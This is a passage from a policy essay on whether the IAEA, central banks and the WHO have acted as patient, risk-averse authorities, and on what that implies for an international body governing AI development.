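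Miller's result would not settle the question for a risk-averse planner, though. A 40% increase in a yearly chance of 0.20% is 0.08 percentage points, which would add about two weapons programmes across fifty countries over fifty years. That is too few for these tests to detect reliably but enough to matter a great deal. A cautious agency could have promoted reactors while refusing help with the fuel cycle until the evidence was better. Fuhrmann similarly recommends that exporters require customers to give up enriching uranium and extracting plutonium themselves, since both can produce material for bombs.

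### What Iraq hid

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991. In a 1983 report, the CIA had found no identifiable weapons programme and wrongly judged that one would depend critically on a foreign-supplied reactor.

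The IAEA's inspectors had been visiting Iraq's main nuclear site about twice a year. Under the standard agreement, a government listed its nuclear material, and inspectors counted it, sealed it and checked the records. Inspectors could detect when listed material went missing, but the method was a poor way to find anything a government had never listed. Some of Iraq's secret work went on in other buildings at the same site.

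The agency reacted by changing what inspectors looked for. In 1992 its board of governors confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared places, and in 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and sample surfaces for traces of secret work.

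This response resembles a planner's in one important respect. The agency tightened its checks after bad news, but it also learned to make fewer routine visits to a state that accepts the protocol once years of evidence reveal nothing hidden.

But the improvement took six years, and each state could refuse it. Iran signed the protocol in 2003, stopped applying it in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. While the agency was drafting the text, countries with large nuclear industries worried about cost and trade secrets. The agency's dual mandate may also have slowed progress. Roberts finds in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that conflicting goals inside the agency sometimes delay new inspection tools, because it is unclear whether assistance, safety or the prevention of military use should come first.

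Roberts also doubts that the system could react quickly enough to a real diversion. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, the amount it counts as enough for a bomb, within about a month. But it estimates that turning the plutonium into weapon parts could take one to three weeks.

### Safety rules after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Governments kept even tighter control over reactor safety. The IAEA writes detailed safety standards, but they bind a country only on projects the agency assists. Otherwise, each government decides whether to adopt them.

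The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, and Sweden detected the fallout before Moscow admitted the accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on two treaties, one requiring countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours and the other arranging emergency help. A treaty on preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came into force only in 1996. It relies on members reviewing each other's reports and sets no penalty for a poor report.

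After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, the agency's members endorsed an action plan of voluntary measures. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to push owners of older reactors to upgrade them towards modern standards. The US and others opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

| Failure | New binding duties | What stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|
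| Chernobyl, 1986 | Prompt reporting of accidents; later, general safety duties and peer review for members of the convention | The IAEA's detailed standards and visits by its safety teams |
| Iraq, found in 1991 | Wider reporting and access under the Additional Protocol | Whether to accept the protocol |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None worldwide | The action plan and the declaration on older reactors |

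The sequence is hard to explain as risk aversion. A planner that feared very large losses would have wanted the reporting rule before Chernobyl, and would have upgraded old reactors whether or not one had recently melted down. It is equally hard to blame the agency's staff, since governments' objections defeated the Swiss amendment.

### The American regulator that Congress split

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member to separate its safety regulator from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The rule reflects experiences such as the US Atomic Energy Commission's. The IAEA, the convention's secretariat, has never had to separate its own safety and promotional functions.

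In 1954 Congress gave the commission the job of both helping private companies build nuclear power stations and deciding whether those stations were safe. In the mid-1960s the commission revisited an earlier study of reactor accidents and found that the consequences could be considerably worse than the study had estimated, but it did not publish this work until 1973. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that they had doubts about the emergency cooling systems it was prepared to accept. By then few people still defended the commission as a neutral judge.

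The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

Separation gave safety officials a clearer task, but its effect on caution is hard to measure. In the same years, electricity companies were cancelling reactors because costs had risen and demand had slowed, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened under the new regulator.

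A separate regulator can also overlook a danger that falls outside its usual work. In 2012 the NRC licensed a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers, a method that might be easier to hide than older ones. The NRC essentially ignored non-proliferation during the three-year review, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. Among those with detailed knowledge of the process, only the applicant, GE Hitachi, had tried to assess this danger. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

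The separation of nuclear regulation from promotion also doesn't last if politicians want growth. An executive order of May 2025 required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers.

### Iran, nuclear expansion and Grossi's view of AI

Iran's case shows that the IAEA can find out a lot about a country's nuclear programme but has little say in what is done about it. Opponents of the Iranian government revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency could not punish Iran or intervene, only report it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and eventually a deal limited Iran's programme under close inspection from 2016. The first Trump administration left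 the deal in 2018, although the inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to it.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, observes that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings and that the bombing happened anyway. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, so the agency knew less than it had before the attacks.

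That same month, the IAEA signed an agreement with the World Bank to help developing countries introduce or expand nuclear power. The bank had just dropped its decades-long ban on financing nuclear power. The agency has also argued at climate conferences that the world needs more nuclear energy to reach net zero emissions.

The agency's support for growth isn't necessarily a sign of impatience. A patient planner worried about climate change might well want more reactors, just as some of the planners in the models of AI risk wanted faster progress. The agency's duty to encourage expansion is worrying because it applies even if the dangers turn out to outweigh the benefits.

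Grossi has also expressed doubts about a similar arrangement for AI. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published a July 2026 interview with him as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), or "Grossi opposes global control of artificial intelligence". His words were a little milder than the headline. He said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because nobody could cover everything happening in Russia, China and the US and then pretend to be managing it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria.

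Grossi also wanted to work with the leading AI companies to obtain "certain minimum guarantees", as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, which sells reactors around the world. So the head of the agency most often proposed as a model for restraining AI was recommending cooperation with the industry and a minimum standard, rather than a body that sets the pace of AI development. Grossi is not an authority on AI, and the complexity of algorithms is a weak objection to counting chips or data centres. His answer is better evidence of what the head of such an agency considers realistic.

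### How much of this was the agency's choice?

The agency's best defence is that states never gave it the power to order restraint. The Baruch Plan would have given that power to an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Promoting nuclear power compromised the IAEA, but without that promotion fewer governments might have let inspectors in, and there might have been no inspection at all. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s, though nobody knows how much of this is due to the agency.

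This defence covers what the agency could not do, but the agency had some choice about the aid it gave. Its board froze or restricted 22 of its 55 aid projects in Iran in 2007, after the Security Council had imposed sanctions and more than four years after the secret sites were revealed. Member governments share the responsibility because they sit on the board and approve the aid, but an organisation that put caution first would probably have acted sooner.

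Of the five claims in the planner assumption, the claim that there is a single decision-maker fits the IAEA's history least. American policy on Iran reversed after an election, though the inspectors' evidence had hardly changed. The claim about avoiding very large losses also fits poorly, since the important rules came after the disasters they might have prevented.

The record better supports the claim that the authority serves the public. Nobody has shown that the nuclear industry steered the inspectors, and promoting nuclear energy was in the agency's Statute from the start, so it wasn't mission drift. If anything, the agency drifted towards caution. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, notes that people now associate it most closely with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, despite its much wider mandate.

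The evidence on patience is mixed, because nuclear power has long-run benefits as well as long-run dangers. The IAEA never set a pace for nuclear power, so its history can't show whether an authority would keep to a slow pace once it had chosen one. Its history does show that members can escape inspection. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

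### Where AI differs from nuclear material

An AI authority might locate what it needs to count more easily than the IAEA does. Brundage points out that TSMC alone makes the most advanced chips and ASML alone makes the machines TSMC depends on, while nine countries already have nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) replies that this concentration is temporary, that smugglers have already moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, and that better algorithms reduce the need for such chips. Developers can also copy a trained model without limit, which nobody can do with enriched uranium.

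A more serious problem is that an AI authority may have much less time to respond. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could respond if it broke the rules. Brundage thinks that for some dangerous changes to an AI system, that period could be hours or even seconds. An authority that learned from accidents as slowly as the IAEA did would work only if the first accidents were survivable.

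Governments also accepted nuclear inspection after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. Wasil notes that experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable danger, so an AI authority might have to ask its members for restraint before they had seen the danger.

The IAEA's bargain would also be riskier with AI. Power stations and bombs are distinct enough that the agency can promote one and try to prevent the other, and the worst trouble arises where their technologies overlap, in enrichment and plutonium extraction. With advanced AI, the system that members want for medicine or research may be the same one that could escape control. An authority that attracted members by promising access to the most capable models would be spreading the systems it was supposed to contain. Offering older models or finished medicines would be safer, but governments that could already download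 a good model might not accept inspectors in return for one.

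## Are central banks the patient planners they were designed to be?

Governments let central banks influence the pace of whole economies, though they never let the IAEA set the pace of nuclear power. A central bank controls a short-term interest rate. When it lowers the rate, people borrow and spend more and companies hire, but prices may rise faster a year or two later. An elected government is tempted to take the jobs now and leave the inflation to its successor. Many governments have therefore handed the decision to officials they can't easily dismiss. Central banks are the best case for the planner assumption because governments designed them to be more patient than governments are.

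### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

The standard account of this temptation is Barro and Gordon's *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (2019), a reprint of a 1983 paper. In the usual textbook version, π is inflation, measured from the rate society would ideally like, and πᵉ is the inflation people expect when they agree wages. Output is

y = y* + b(π − πᵉ),

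where y* is the output the economy can sustain. Surprise inflation makes workers cheaper than they expected to be, so companies hire more, and b measures how much output rises as a result. The policymaker dislikes inflation but would also like output to be k above y*, and so minimises the loss

π² + λ(y − y* − k)².

Here λ (lambda) is the weight on output relative to inflation. Putting the first equation into the second and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives

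π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0.

People understand what the policymaker wants, so policy can't surprise them systematically. If they expect the inflation they get, πᵉ equals π and the equation reduces to

π = λbk.

This is the inflation bias. Society gets the extra inflation and no extra output.

Suppose b = 1, k = 2 and λ = 1, and the government promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise, the government's best choice is 1% inflation, which raises output by 1% and cuts the loss from 4 to 2. Once people expect 1%, its best choice is 1.5%, and once they expect 1.5%, it is 1.75%. The process ends at 2%, where a further surprise is no longer worth the extra inflation. Output is then back at y* and the loss is 8, twice the loss if the government had kept its promise. With λ = 0.5, the process ends at 1%.

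The two-state council discussed earlier abandoned its plans because its members had different discount rates. Here, a single policymaker also abandons its plans, even though its preferences don't change.

Patience helps if the policymaker has a reputation to lose. In the example, breaking the promise reduces this year's loss by 2, but if people then expect 2% inflation next year, it raises next year's loss from 4 to 8. A policymaker who gives next year at least half as much weight as this year will therefore keep the promise. A planner would easily meet that condition, but a government six months from an election might not. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reach a less hopeful result. In their model, fear of losing credibility generally can't enforce the ideal rule, only something between it and the biased outcome, and a higher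 discount rate brings inflation closer to the biased outcome.

Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) in the mid-1990s, doubted that the model described real central bankers. He argued that they know about the trap and don't aim for more output than the economy can sustain. That makes k zero, which removes the bias. If Blinder is right, an AI authority's professional culture could matter as much as its rules.

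### A banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) suggested that society could gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example, society has a λ of 1 and gets 2% inflation if it sets policy itself. A banker with a λ of 0.5 would lower that to 1%.

The drawback is that a banker who strongly dislikes inflation does less to protect output from unexpected shocks. Suppose a jump in oil prices would cut output by 4% if inflation stayed at the level people expected. The banker can reduce the fall in output by allowing inflation to rise above that level, but will not allow much. The last column of the table gives society's average loss, calculated with society's own λ of 1, if shocks in both directions have a typical size (a standard deviation) of 4%.

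| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Output lost in the oil shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banker with society's preferences (λ = 1) | 2% | 2% | 16 |
| A banker with λ = 0.5 | 1% | 2.7% | 13.9 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation (λ = 0) | 0% | 4% | 20 |
| A banker with λ = 1 and a target two points lower | 0% | 2% | 12 |

The banker who cares only about inflation does more harm than one with no special dislike of it. Rogoff's ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, which here means a λ of about 0.53. If shocks are typically 1% instead of 4%, the best λ falls to about 0.14, because responding flexibly to smaller shocks helps less.

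The last row shows a later remedy from Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. Society appoints a banker with ordinary preferences and sets the inflation target below the rate it wants by the amount of the bias. This removes the bias without weakening the response to shocks, as long as a rise in unemployment doesn't persist into later years.

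An AI authority could try both remedies. Officials more risk-averse than their governments would offset the temptation to take one more step, but they might refuse a useful medical AI system during a pandemic. A strict target would avoid this problem, but only if governments could agree on what to measure.

### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known test in 1993, in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. They ranked the central banks of 16 rich countries by legal independence and compared inflation between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, averaged about 3% a year. New Zealand and Spain, near the bottom of the ranking, averaged about 7.6% and 8.5%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, or with how much either varied. Countries therefore seemed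 to get low inflation without weaker or less stable economies, a better result than Rogoff's model predicts.

Sixteen countries are too few to settle much, but later researchers collected far more data. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies and found that journals had favoured results showing that independence lowers inflation, but a real effect remained after they corrected for this. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) examined 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and also found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation.

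The main objection is that a country that hates inflation will both create an independent central bank and keep inflation low. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and would probably have punished any government that let it happen again. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other lenders, who lose from inflation, lobby for independence and then defend the central bank's decisions. If so, a law granting independence would achieve little where these lobbies are weak. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries after they accounted for other characteristics, such as openness to trade.

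Britain is a cleaner test, because its government made the Bank of England independent in May 1997 with almost no warning. British attitudes to inflation can't have changed much that week, yet the long-run inflation expectations implied by bond prices fell at once. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010) found that these expectations had responded to economic news before the change and largely stopped doing so afterwards. Investors evidently thought the new arrangement would last.

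The US shows that legal independence isn't enough. American inflation passed 12% in 1974 and 14% in 1980, then fell to around 3% by 1983 after the Fed, under Paul Volcker, raised interest rates far enough to cause a deep recession. Congress had not made the Fed more independent during that time. One difference was that President Nixon had repeatedly pressed the Fed's earlier chair, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election. Thomas Drechsel (2024) used records of meetings between presidents and Fed officials to measure the effects of such pressure. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade and brings no lasting gain in output.

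I think central bank independence lowers inflation, but by less than the early comparisons suggested, and mainly where politicians respect it. Independence makes the bank more patient than the government, but it only works if the government is patient enough not to interfere.

### How central bankers treat risk

Central bankers give extra weight to what they have lived through, whereas a planner would weigh all the available evidence. In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Ulrike Malmendier, Stefan Nagel and Zhen Yan (2021) studied every member of the Fed's rate-setting committee since 1951. They estimated what inflation each member would forecast based on the inflation in that member's lifetime, with more weight on recent years. Members with higher forecasts were more likely to vote for higher interest rates than the committee chose, and they used tougher language in speeches. Henry Wallich,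 who had lived through the German hyperinflation as a child, dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the committee's history.

These officials all had the same statistics and expert staff. Their experience seems to have changed what they expected rather than how averse they were to a given risk. Wallich may therefore not have had a higher γ than other members, but the effect on policy is similar. This is discouraging for an AI authority, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Its officials' experience would consist of useful products and frightening predictions that had not come true.

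Committees may correct some individual errors. Blinder and John Morgan (2005), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, had Princeton students manage a simulated economy, first alone and then in groups of five. A shock hit the economy at an unannounced time, and the players had to notice it among random fluctuations and change the interest rate. They lost points for each change, so reacting to a false alarm could lower their score, as could waiting too long. Groups made better decisions than individuals and needed no more data before acting. It made no difference whether the groups decided by majority or unanimously.

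The students shared one goal and one score, so the experiment is a better model of the Fed than of a council of governments. Requiring unanimity does little harm when everyone wants the same thing. On such a council, the US and China would each have their own interests, and either could gain by refusing to agree.

Central banks have also treated some errors as worse than others. Paolo Surico (2007) found that before 1979 the Fed cut interest rates more when output fell than it raised them when output rose by the same amount, which helped to push inflation up. This asymmetry disappeared after 1979. Juan Dolado and colleagues (2004) found that in the Volcker years and afterwards the Fed had the opposite concern, and reacted more strongly to inflation above its goal than below it. The European Central Bank (ECB) wrote a similar preference into its target, which until 2021 was inflation "below,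 but close to, 2%".

So officials at the same institution feared recession more in one decade and inflation more in another, depending on which had done harm most recently. This is a kind of risk aversion, but it would not protect against a danger with no precedent.

### New tasks and a late response

Central banks have taken on much more work since the 2008 financial crisis. They bought government bonds to support their economies when interest rates were close to zero, and the Fed's holdings of bonds and other assets grew from about $0.9 trillion to almost $9 trillion by 2022. Congress gave the Fed more authority over large financial companies in 2010. The Bank of England took over supervising British banks in 2013, and the ECB began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014. Several central banks also started work on the financial risks of climate change.

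Legislatures assigned the supervisory tasks, and central banks bought bonds to meet their existing goals for inflation and employment, so most of this was not mission drift. But when a central bank buys trillions in government debt and studies climate policy, politicians have more reasons to want control of it. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, argued in a 2025 lecture that the Fed had caused some of its own political trouble by taking on work that belonged to others.

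Bond purchases could also have given central banks a selfish reason to keep interest rates low. When rates rise, a central bank pays more interest to commercial banks but earns no more on the bonds it already holds. The Fed lost about $114 billion this way in 2023. It still raised rates by more than five percentage points in 16 months, so the prospect of losses doesn't seem to have influenced it much.

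The Fed had started late, however. American inflation passed 5% in May 2021, and many officials expected it to fall once supply problems from the pandemic eased. The Fed kept its rate near zero and went on buying bonds until March 2022, when inflation was around 8%. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in June. The Bank of England first raised rates in December 2021, and the ECB waited until July 2022. Brazil's central bank began raising rates in March 2021, a year before the Fed. Many Brazilians remember the hyperinflation of the early 1990s, so Brazil's earlier start fits what Malmendier and colleagues found.

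Part of the Fed's delay came from a promise it made in 2020, after inflation had been too low for most of the previous decade. It said it would respond when employment was too low but no longer when employment merely looked too high, and that it would keep its rate near zero until the economy had reached full employment and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for a while. This was a sensible response to low inflation, but it constrained the Fed when inflation became too high. The Fed dropped the asymmetry about employment in 2025. An AI authority that bound itself to a schedule could likewise be too slow to tighten its rules or too slow to loosen them.

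In the Fed's defence, officials could not have foreseen Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which raised energy prices in 2022, and earlier rate rises might have put people out of work. By mid-2023 inflation had fallen to 3% without a recession, partly because people still expected it to be low in the long run. The Fed's reputation had survived a serious error, which made the error easier to correct. But by the Fed's preferred measure, American inflation was still 3.3% in the year to July 2026 and had been above the 2% target for nearly six years, according to *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (Irwin, 2026).

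### Political pressure on the Federal Reserve

President Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and since 2025 his administration has tried to remove or prosecute Fed officials. In August 2025 he announced he was firing Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. Cook denies it. The Justice Department also opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the chair, over the cost of renovating two Fed buildings, which had risen from $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion. A judge blocked the investigation, and prosecutors dropped it in April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026). Thom Tillis, a senator from Trump's own party, had helped to bring this about. Fortune (2026) reported that his opposition alone was enough to stall the nomination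 of Warsh as Powell's successor, and that he dropped his opposition only when the investigation ended.

The Supreme Court ruled on Cook's case on 29 June 2026. By law, governors serve for 14 years unless the president removes them "for cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held by five votes to four that this protection is constitutional, that judges can review a dismissal, and that a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The Court also let Cook stay in office while her case continues. It did not define "cause" beyond saying that the threshold is substantial, and it did not decide whether the allegation against Cook would meet it.

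On the same day, the Court ruled in another case that presidents may fire the heads of most other independent agencies at will. The Fed is so far the only exception. *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (Rugaber, 2026) quotes the law professor Kathryn Judge, who thinks the Fed's independence has weakened because the general principle behind it is gone.

The White House has set up a three-member committee, including Trump's chief economic adviser, to consider whether there is cause to fire Cook. She has refused to appear at the hearing, and her lawyer called the process a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has scheduled the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused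 Performance* (2026).

The pressure has not clearly changed interest rates. In September 2026, Trump threatened to halt trade with many countries unless the Fed lowered rates. The committee voted unanimously to raise them by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75% and 4%, less than two months before the midterm elections. According to Irwin, Warsh had to choose between his own tough words on inflation and the wishes of the president who nominated him. Asked about the trade threat, Warsh said that independence was "a two-way street" and that the Fed should leave trade policy to others.

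The next decision is harder to interpret. On 28 October, six days before the elections, the committee left rates unchanged even though it still described inflation as elevated. *Federal Reserve expected to tap brakes on rate hikes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Trump's allies had urged it not to raise them so close to the vote. *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (Rainey, 2026) notes that two of the twelve members, including Cook, voted for another rise. Warsh largely avoided explaining the decision, but he said that higher productivity lets the economy grow faster without causing inflation. That may well be true, but a central bank giving in to pressure could offer the same reason, and one meeting isn't enough to tell whether this one did. The committee had, however, raised rates in September, which a bank that simply followed the election calendar would not have done.

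### Which conditions would an AI authority share?

Central banks have been patient mostly because their job makes patience easy to check. Inflation is one number, and statistical offices outside the central bank publish it every month. The Fed's second goal, employment, is also measurable. An AI authority could measure computation just as precisely, but computation is only a rough proxy for danger, and nobody publishes a monthly measure of the danger itself. The MIRI draft's conditions for ending the halt include no number that an outsider could use to show that the authority had given in to pressure.

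Of the conditions central banks work under, feedback is the one an AI authority would miss most. A central bank that keeps rates too low sees the result within a year or two, and bond markets often react within minutes. Even with this information, the Fed was about a year late in 2021. The delay was tolerable because later policy can contain the damage from rising prices. An AI authority like the one compared with the IAEA might not have that much time. The Fed's own feedback will also come slightly less often, because according to Rainey it plans to cut its rate-setting meetings from eight a year to six by 2028 and use the other two to discuss long-term trends.

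An AI authority could easily copy central bankers' secure terms. Fed governors serve for 14 years, and members of the ECB's executive board serve for eight and cannot be reappointed. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets the Executive Council recall the Director-General at any time. The recall power is presumably meant to help Washington and Beijing trust the arrangement, but it would leave the Director-General with little more freedom to be patient than the two governments have.

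Legal backing is harder to provide, because a fixed term protects an official only to the extent that a court enforces it. José Bustani led the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons until 2002, when its members voted to dismiss him before his term ended, after an American campaign against him. A tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him money, but he did not get his job back. The Trump administration argued that Cook, too, should wait until the end of her case for any remedy, which would probably have been back pay. The Supreme Court disagreed because such a rule would have interfered with the Fed's independence.

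National AI regulators might be no safer. Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies, so the plan's caution would depend partly on an American agency. The Supreme Court justified its exception for the Fed by pointing to the national banks of the early republic. The Congressional Research Service suggests that other agencies might need a similar precedent from the founding era, and there is no obvious one for AI.

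The ECB shows that an international body's independence can be effectively protected. A treaty guarantees it, and every EU member state would have to agree to change that treaty. When Latvia suspended the governor of its central bank in 2018 during a corruption investigation, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. Latvia obeyed, as EU members usually do. The US and China, by contrast, have no common court whose orders both would follow.

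## How has the WHO acted under uncertain, catastrophic threats?

A central bank usually learns within a year or two whether it judged inflation correctly. The World Health Organization (WHO) often has to judge a possible catastrophe from a few hundred suspected cases, and the disease keeps spreading while the WHO waits for better evidence. An AI authority would be in a similar position after the first signs that a system was dangerous.

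### The power to declare an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which bind every WHO member state, allow the WHO's Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* gives the legal test, which requires an "extraordinary event" that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

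Governments supply much of the WHO's information. According to *Global Public Health Security*, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event meets at least two of four criteria. The criteria are that the event is serious, is unusual, carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, and carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

The Director-General consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts but makes the final decision alone, according to *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*. A declaration leads to recommendations, for example on screening travellers. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", in the text reproduced by the WHO's office for the Americas (PAHO, 2023), so the WHO cannot compel countries to follow them. An AI authority with the same power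 could announce that a training run was dangerous but couldn't stop it.

### Influenza in 2009 and the charge of exaggeration

In April 2009 a new influenza virus was spreading in Mexico and the US, and nobody yet knew how deadly it was. The first emergency committee met by teleconference on 25 April, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency the same day and a pandemic in June.

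The illness turned out to be mild for most people, and governments were left with vaccines they didn't need. Critics claimed that the WHO had overreacted under pressure from vaccine makers, as People's Health Movement's *13.02 Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* records. They also accused it of removing references to severity from its pandemic guidelines that April, which the WHO denied, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010).

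The WHO's secrecy made these charges harder to answer. It had withheld the committee members' names, saying that this protected them from outside pressure. When it published the names in August 2010, several members turned out to have ties to drug companies. The journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter also found that experts who helped write the WHO's 2004 advice on stockpiling influenza drugs had taken money from the manufacturers.

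Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, led the official review, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). It criticised the secrecy and the weak rules on disclosing interests but found "no evidence of malfeasance" (Infection Control Today, *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response*). Capture was not proven by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because nobody showed that the companies caused the decision. Still, an expert who received money from a vaccine maker should not have been giving advice in secret.

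The charge of exaggeration looks weaker now than in 2010. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but Fatimah Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. In any case, an alarm should be judged by what officials knew when they raised it. A planner who feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza would probably have declared an emergency in April 2009 too, though a planner who acted on that fear would overestimate the severity of most outbreaks.

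### Ebola in 2014 and the charge of delay

By 24 March 2014, Guinea had 111 suspected cases of Ebola and 79 deaths, and officials feared that the virus would spread to Sierra Leone and Liberia. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017) reconstructs the WHO's response from internal documents. In June, one senior official, Keiji Fukuda, warned Director-General Margaret Chan that the affected countries might see an emergency declaration as a "hostile act" and stop cooperating. Another, Sylvie Briand, wrote that the resulting recommendations could hurt those countries without helping public health. Chan declared an emergency on 8 August, after about 930 people had died. The epidemic killed more than 11,300 people in total.

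The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an independent group appointed to review the response, called the delay "significant and unjustifiable". It found that experienced staff had sent warnings that either never reached senior leaders or made little impression on them. The causes it listed included reluctance to challenge governments, worries about trade, poor data and earlier criticism of the WHO over influenza.

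Honigsbaum offers a different explanation. Earlier outbreaks had been small and mostly burned out, so experts saw Ebola as a neglected tropical disease that basic hygiene could contain. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, returned from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. Official figures seemed to confirm this, but many families were hiding sick relatives because they distrusted the foreign medical teams. By late July the three countries were recording more than 250 new cases a week.

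If this is right, the officials were less timid than the panel suggests. They relied on experience that did not apply to the new situation, much like the central bankers whose forecasts reflected the inflation they had lived through.

### COVID-19 and mpox

The committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020. China had reported 557 cases and 17 deaths and had confirmed that the virus spread between people. The members were almost evenly divided over whether to declare an emergency. Several thought it was too early, given that there was no intermediate level of alert. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency.

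Jee (2020), a member of the committee, recounts in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that it met again on 30 January. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had 83 cases between them. Tedros declared an emergency that day. He stressed the danger to countries with weaker health systems, according to *Note from the editors* (2020).

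An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that the WHO's Director-General could have declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 22 January 2020, about a week before he did. The panel was more critical of the response afterwards, when many governments waited through February to see how bad things would get. An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

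Mpox, a viral disease that causes painful sores, was the next test. In June 2022, when it had spread to 47 countries with about 3,000 cases, most of the committee advised against declaring an emergency. A month later there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, but only five deaths. The committee still opposed a declaration, nine to six, but Tedros declared an emergency anyway. He ended it in May 2023, then declared another in August 2024 after a new strain began spreading from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had recorded more than 500 deaths that year. In *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, Cullinan (2026) reports the view that an emergency declaration is a sign that earlier efforts have failed.

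### The fastest alarm so far

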